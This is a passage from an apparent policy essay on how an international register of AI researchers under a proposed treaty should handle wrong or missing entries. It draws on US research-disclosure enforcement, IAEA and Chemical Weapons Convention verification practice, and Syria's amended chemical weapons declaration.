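Those routine errors could also make real cheating harder to detect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country should declare 5,000 people and accidentally leaves out 2 percent, or 100. It also hides a team of 20. Inspectors find half of the accidental omissions but only a tenth of the hidden team, because the government has worked to conceal it. They now have 52 missing names, two of them from the hidden team. If clearer definitions cut the accidental omissions to 20, inspectors would have 12 names, and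 the same two would be much easier to notice. The American lessons about disclosure forms would therefore matter even in an agreement aimed at determined cheats.

Declaring AI researchers would also cause fear, but its effects would be harder to judge. American agencies did not want scientists to give up legitimate research, so a chilling effect was plainly harmful. An agreement that banned frontier research would be intended to make some people stop. Under the draft treaty, work on medicine, materials and climate should continue, but some of the people doing it may use methods close enough to the restricted ones that they would have to be registered. In the United States, research suffered among thousands of scientists with Chinese co-authors, though very few of them were under investigation. AI researchers in permitted fields might likewise avoid useful work if it could bring them to the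 attention of two governments.

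## How should a register of AI researchers handle wrong or missing entries?

The body that runs a register should ask about a wrong entry before accusing anyone of hiding something, and should let states and companies correct honest mistakes without penalty, because most wrong entries would probably be mistakes. Cheats could also claim to have made honest mistakes, so the register would need deadlines, a record of repeated omissions, and evidence that the declaring state does not control.

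### Most flags would not be concealment

Suppose a register lists 10,000 people, with one entry each (all numbers here are invented). 300 entries are wrong, 30 of them deliberately. An automated check catches 80 percent of the wrong entries, whether deliberate or not, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 9,700 correct ones. The table also gives the result for a check that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent.

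| Flagged entries | 1% false-flag rate | 0.1% false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong | 24 | 24 |
| Wrong by mistake | 216 | 216 |
| Correct | 97 | 10 |
| Total | 337 | 250 |
| Share that are deliberate | 7% | 10% |

Cutting the false-flag rate to a tenth barely helps, because most flagged entries really are wrong. Clearer rules would help more. If they reduced honest mistakes from 270 to 54, 14 percent of flagged entries would be deliberately wrong with the cruder check and 31 percent with the better one.

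If inspectors treated all 337 flags as concealment, they would make 313 false accusations to catch 24 deliberate omissions, or about 13 false accusations for each correct one. Of the 313 entries behind those false accusations, 97 would have nothing wrong with them. Inspectors would also still miss six deliberate omissions. Honest companies would soon send every question to their lawyers and tell inspectors as little as they could.

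The example also probably overstates how well the check would work, since an entry that someone has worked to falsify should be harder to catch than a mistake. If the check caught only a tenth of the deliberately false entries, they would make up three of 316 flags.

### List what counts

Several American prosecutions of scientists failed because nobody had clearly asked for the information they left out. A register should list the jobs and ties that must be declared, in terms that a personnel office can apply. It might cover anyone who in the past year changed the training code of a model above a stated size, had access to its unreleased weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or approved experiments on it. For each of these people, the company would also declare any second job, paid or unpaid, that took more than ten days a year.

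Under this rule, a company would declare a manager who approves experiments, even one who writes no code, but not a contractor who only prepares training data. Institutions have told NIH that the newer American rules set clearer expectations, which should reduce honest mistakes.

If the rules list the kinds of contributors who must be declared, people may arrange their work to fall outside the list. A catch-all question about "anyone else who contributes substantially" would cover some of these cases, but declarants would again have to guess who counts. One compromise is to ask the question but penalize nobody for a wrong answer until inspectors have ruled on that type of case and published the ruling. Inspectors should also judge each entry by the rules in force when the declarant filed it.

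### Let people correct mistakes

A register could open with six months of penalty-free corrections, then allow 30 days to correct a mistake after it is discovered. The United States considered an amnesty in 2021 but never tried one, so there is no American evidence of how many hidden ties one would have revealed. The main argument for an amnesty is that a company that discovers it forgot 40 contractors is much more likely to report them if it won't be penalized.

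The protection should cover only the wrong entry. If one of the contractors had been training a banned model, the company would still have to answer for the model. Governments would also need to make the protection binding on their own prosecutors and, as far as national law allows, on employers, who imposed most of the American penalties.

Some declarants would abuse the grace period by leaving people off the register until it ended. A correction made after inspectors have asked about a person is much weaker evidence of honesty than one made before. Inspectors could accept the first such correction without penalty, but they should record it.

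### Ask both the employer and the researcher

A register should copy NSF's 30-day query to the employer. The rule that NSF must tell the university if part of the identity match has failed is also worth copying, since a company is more likely than an inspector to know that it employs two engineers with the same name.

Unlike NSF, inspectors should also contact the researcher, share the same notice and evidence they give the employer, and let the researcher reply directly, because a company protecting its license might blame an engineer for its personnel office's omission. When inspectors close a case, they should give the researcher a written result so that nobody is left in Jane Wu's position.

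A query gives a dishonest declarant time to destroy records or coach witnesses. Inspectors could reduce that risk by securing badge logs and personnel files first, if the agreement gives them access. They may also have to withhold evidence that would expose a whistleblower. A researcher whose government is hiding a project may not dare to answer truthfully, so inspectors should not treat a reply that supports the official account as conclusive.

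### Separate checking from punishment

NSF defines verification as comparing records without punitive action. Its inspector general, who can use subpoenas, searches and arrests, handles investigations. NIH separates the roles less, since the group that considers penalties such as ending a grant includes staff who review the allegations, according to GAO.

Investigators who have spent months building a case are poor judges of whether it is strong enough. They also get better answers from a company that knows they can't fine it. An international agreement could therefore have a technical staff check entries and a council of member states decide on penalties.

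This would be slower, and the council would bring politics into the decision. States might protect an ally despite strong evidence or punish a rival on weak evidence. Publishing the technical findings before the vote would at least make such bias easier to see.

### Check some entries at random

American agencies mostly examined scientists they already suspected, so they never learned how many disclosures were wrong. A register could measure its error rate by checking a random sample of entries by hand each year. At the invented error rate of 3 percent, a sample of 400 would contain about 12 wrong entries, and inspectors could estimate the true rate at roughly 2 to 5 percent. They would expect only one of those errors to be deliberate, so the audit would measure accuracy but do little to catch cheats.

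Sampling the register also cannot reveal who is missing from it. Inspectors would need a second sample from another source, such as data center access logs. If they picked 200 eligible people from the logs and found 190 on the register, they could estimate that about 5 percent of the eligible people in the logs were unregistered. A secret site would not appear in either source.

Random checks cost money and intrude on people nobody suspects. They still seem worthwhile as a way to learn the error rate, particularly if inspectors keep the sample small.

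### Do not select by nationality

A register should adopt NSF's ban on searches by nationality or name. NSF analysts can still narrow a search by research topic or type of institution, and NSF leaves out a scientist's ethnicity and gender when it shares a case with another agency. Inspectors of AI researchers could select people to check at random, by role, or by access to large numbers of chips.

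Some governments would object to leaving nationality out of the register, because foreign intelligence services put particular pressure on their own countries' citizens abroad. Inspectors can still follow up evidence about a particular person or institution. A less obvious drawback is that nobody can use the register to tell whether its checks fall unevenly on one group. A separate body could collect data on nationality in a voluntary survey.

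### How arms-control inspectors ask questions

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification, and the other must answer within ten days. The asking state can also send its request through the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention. The council forwards the request within 24 hours and can demand more information if the answer is inadequate. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the asking state can request a special session. It keeps its right to demand a short-notice inspection throughout.

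The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to judge whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the nuclear material and sites on it are as the state described them, and complete if the state has left nothing out, which is much harder to establish. Before the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside the activities they were inspecting. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, but laboratory analysis of samples indicated that it had done so more than once.

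In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. If inspectors find an inconsistency, they must normally let the state explain before they request access. They may request access first if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, but they may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond. This seems the best available template for queries about AI researchers, because it addresses the risk of tipping off a cheat and keeps the right of reply.

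The IAEA also limits its annual findings to what it has been able to check. For a state without the protocol, it concludes only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use. A register's findings should be as careful, because inspectors could often show that the entries they checked were correct but would need far more evidence to show that nobody was missing.

### Syria's amended declaration

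Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under President Bashar al-Assad, and declared 26 locations connected with its weapons program. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared. But from 2014 they kept finding gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and raised 26 issues with the government. According to Global Issues' *‘Gaps, inconsistencies and discrepancies’ continue over Syria’s chemical weapons stance* (2022), Syria had still not supplied documents that inspectors had been requesting since 2019, and the OPCW could not arrange a 25th round of consultations.

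After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) describes visits to more than 20 locations, interviews with former weapons experts, and dozens of boxes of documents. In May 2026 inspectors reported finding dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that Syria amended its declaration on June 15 to add facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

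So the amendment followed 12 years of questions, but it took a change of government to produce it. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025) records that the new authorities had also told inspectors they did not know what their predecessors had left out. Omissions that began as concealment were therefore now due to ignorance. An AI company that buys a competitor and inherits its secret projects and personnel files could be in a similar position.

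### Could a cheat pass off concealment as error?

Suppose a state hides 20 researchers and inspectors ask about two of them. The state apologizes, adds the two names and keeps the other 18 hidden. It faces no penalty, and it has learned which people the inspectors know about. If the only consequence of getting caught is having to correct the register, a state risks little by hiding researchers.

Syria's history gives this objection some force. In a statement quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said the old regime had withheld information and tried to mislead inspectors. It did so through years of consultations based on the assumption that its declaration could be corrected. But inspectors had no power to force their way in, so a harsher tone might not have got them the truth any sooner.

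Deadlines are a partial answer. In July 2020, after investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, the OPCW's council gave the government 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organization. Assad's government still did not comply. A deadline evidently can't make a government tell the truth if it has decided to lie and can live with the penalty. But it does free the other members from having to prove intent, because failing to answer is itself a breach. Countries enforcing an AI register would then need a penalty that matters more than losing a vote, such as losing access to AI chips.

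The deadline should apply to answering questions and opening sites, not to producing a perfect list. Syria's new government could not have produced such a list, but it could quickly answer questions and open sites.

An error repeated year after year may be honest, because people copy last year's form. In the invented register, 2.7 percent of entries are wrong by honest mistake. An honest entry would be wrong three years running only about once in 50,000 cases if errors were independent from year to year, but copying makes such runs more common. Honest errors also cluster within institutions. Nearly 200 American research institutions asked their scientists the wrong question about shares in private companies, which could have produced the same omission repeatedly with no intent to deceive. Inspectors should therefore start counting repeats only after they have explained the mistake to the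 declarant. If a company then leaves out the same team again, confusion is a much weaker excuse.

The best of these replies is to use evidence that doesn't come from the declarant. Information from other governments suggested that Syria might have had more than 100 relevant locations beyond the 26 it declared, and Syria dropped sarin after it had supposedly declared and destroyed all of it. Inspectors could therefore know that the declaration was false without deciding whether Assad's officials were confused. For AI, the equivalent might be a whistleblower's account, or a large cluster of busy chips at a site with no declared staff.

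Outside evidence showed early on that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was unreliable, but inspectors could not find most of what was missing until they had access to the sites. Some of it may never be found. The army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo. A hidden research team would be easier to move than a stock of cylinders and would leave no chemical residue to sample.

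These replies justify leniency for a first mistake but not for a refusal to cooperate. A declarant that corrects an entry within 30 days would face no penalty. It would have to open its sites and records if it missed the deadline, repeated an omission after inspectors had explained it, or gave an account that outside evidence contradicted. If it refused, the council could impose penalties without proving intent. Some honest but badly run companies would break this rule, so the first penalties should be small.

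The OPCW has since shown this kind of leniency. In July 2026 its council restored Syria's rights by consensus, DW reports, although Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 issues remained open. The original terms required Syria to settle them all first, so members had to create an exception. The exception was reasonable for a new government that had opened its sites and records. It would have been a bad precedent if Assad had still been in power and had only offered a longer list.
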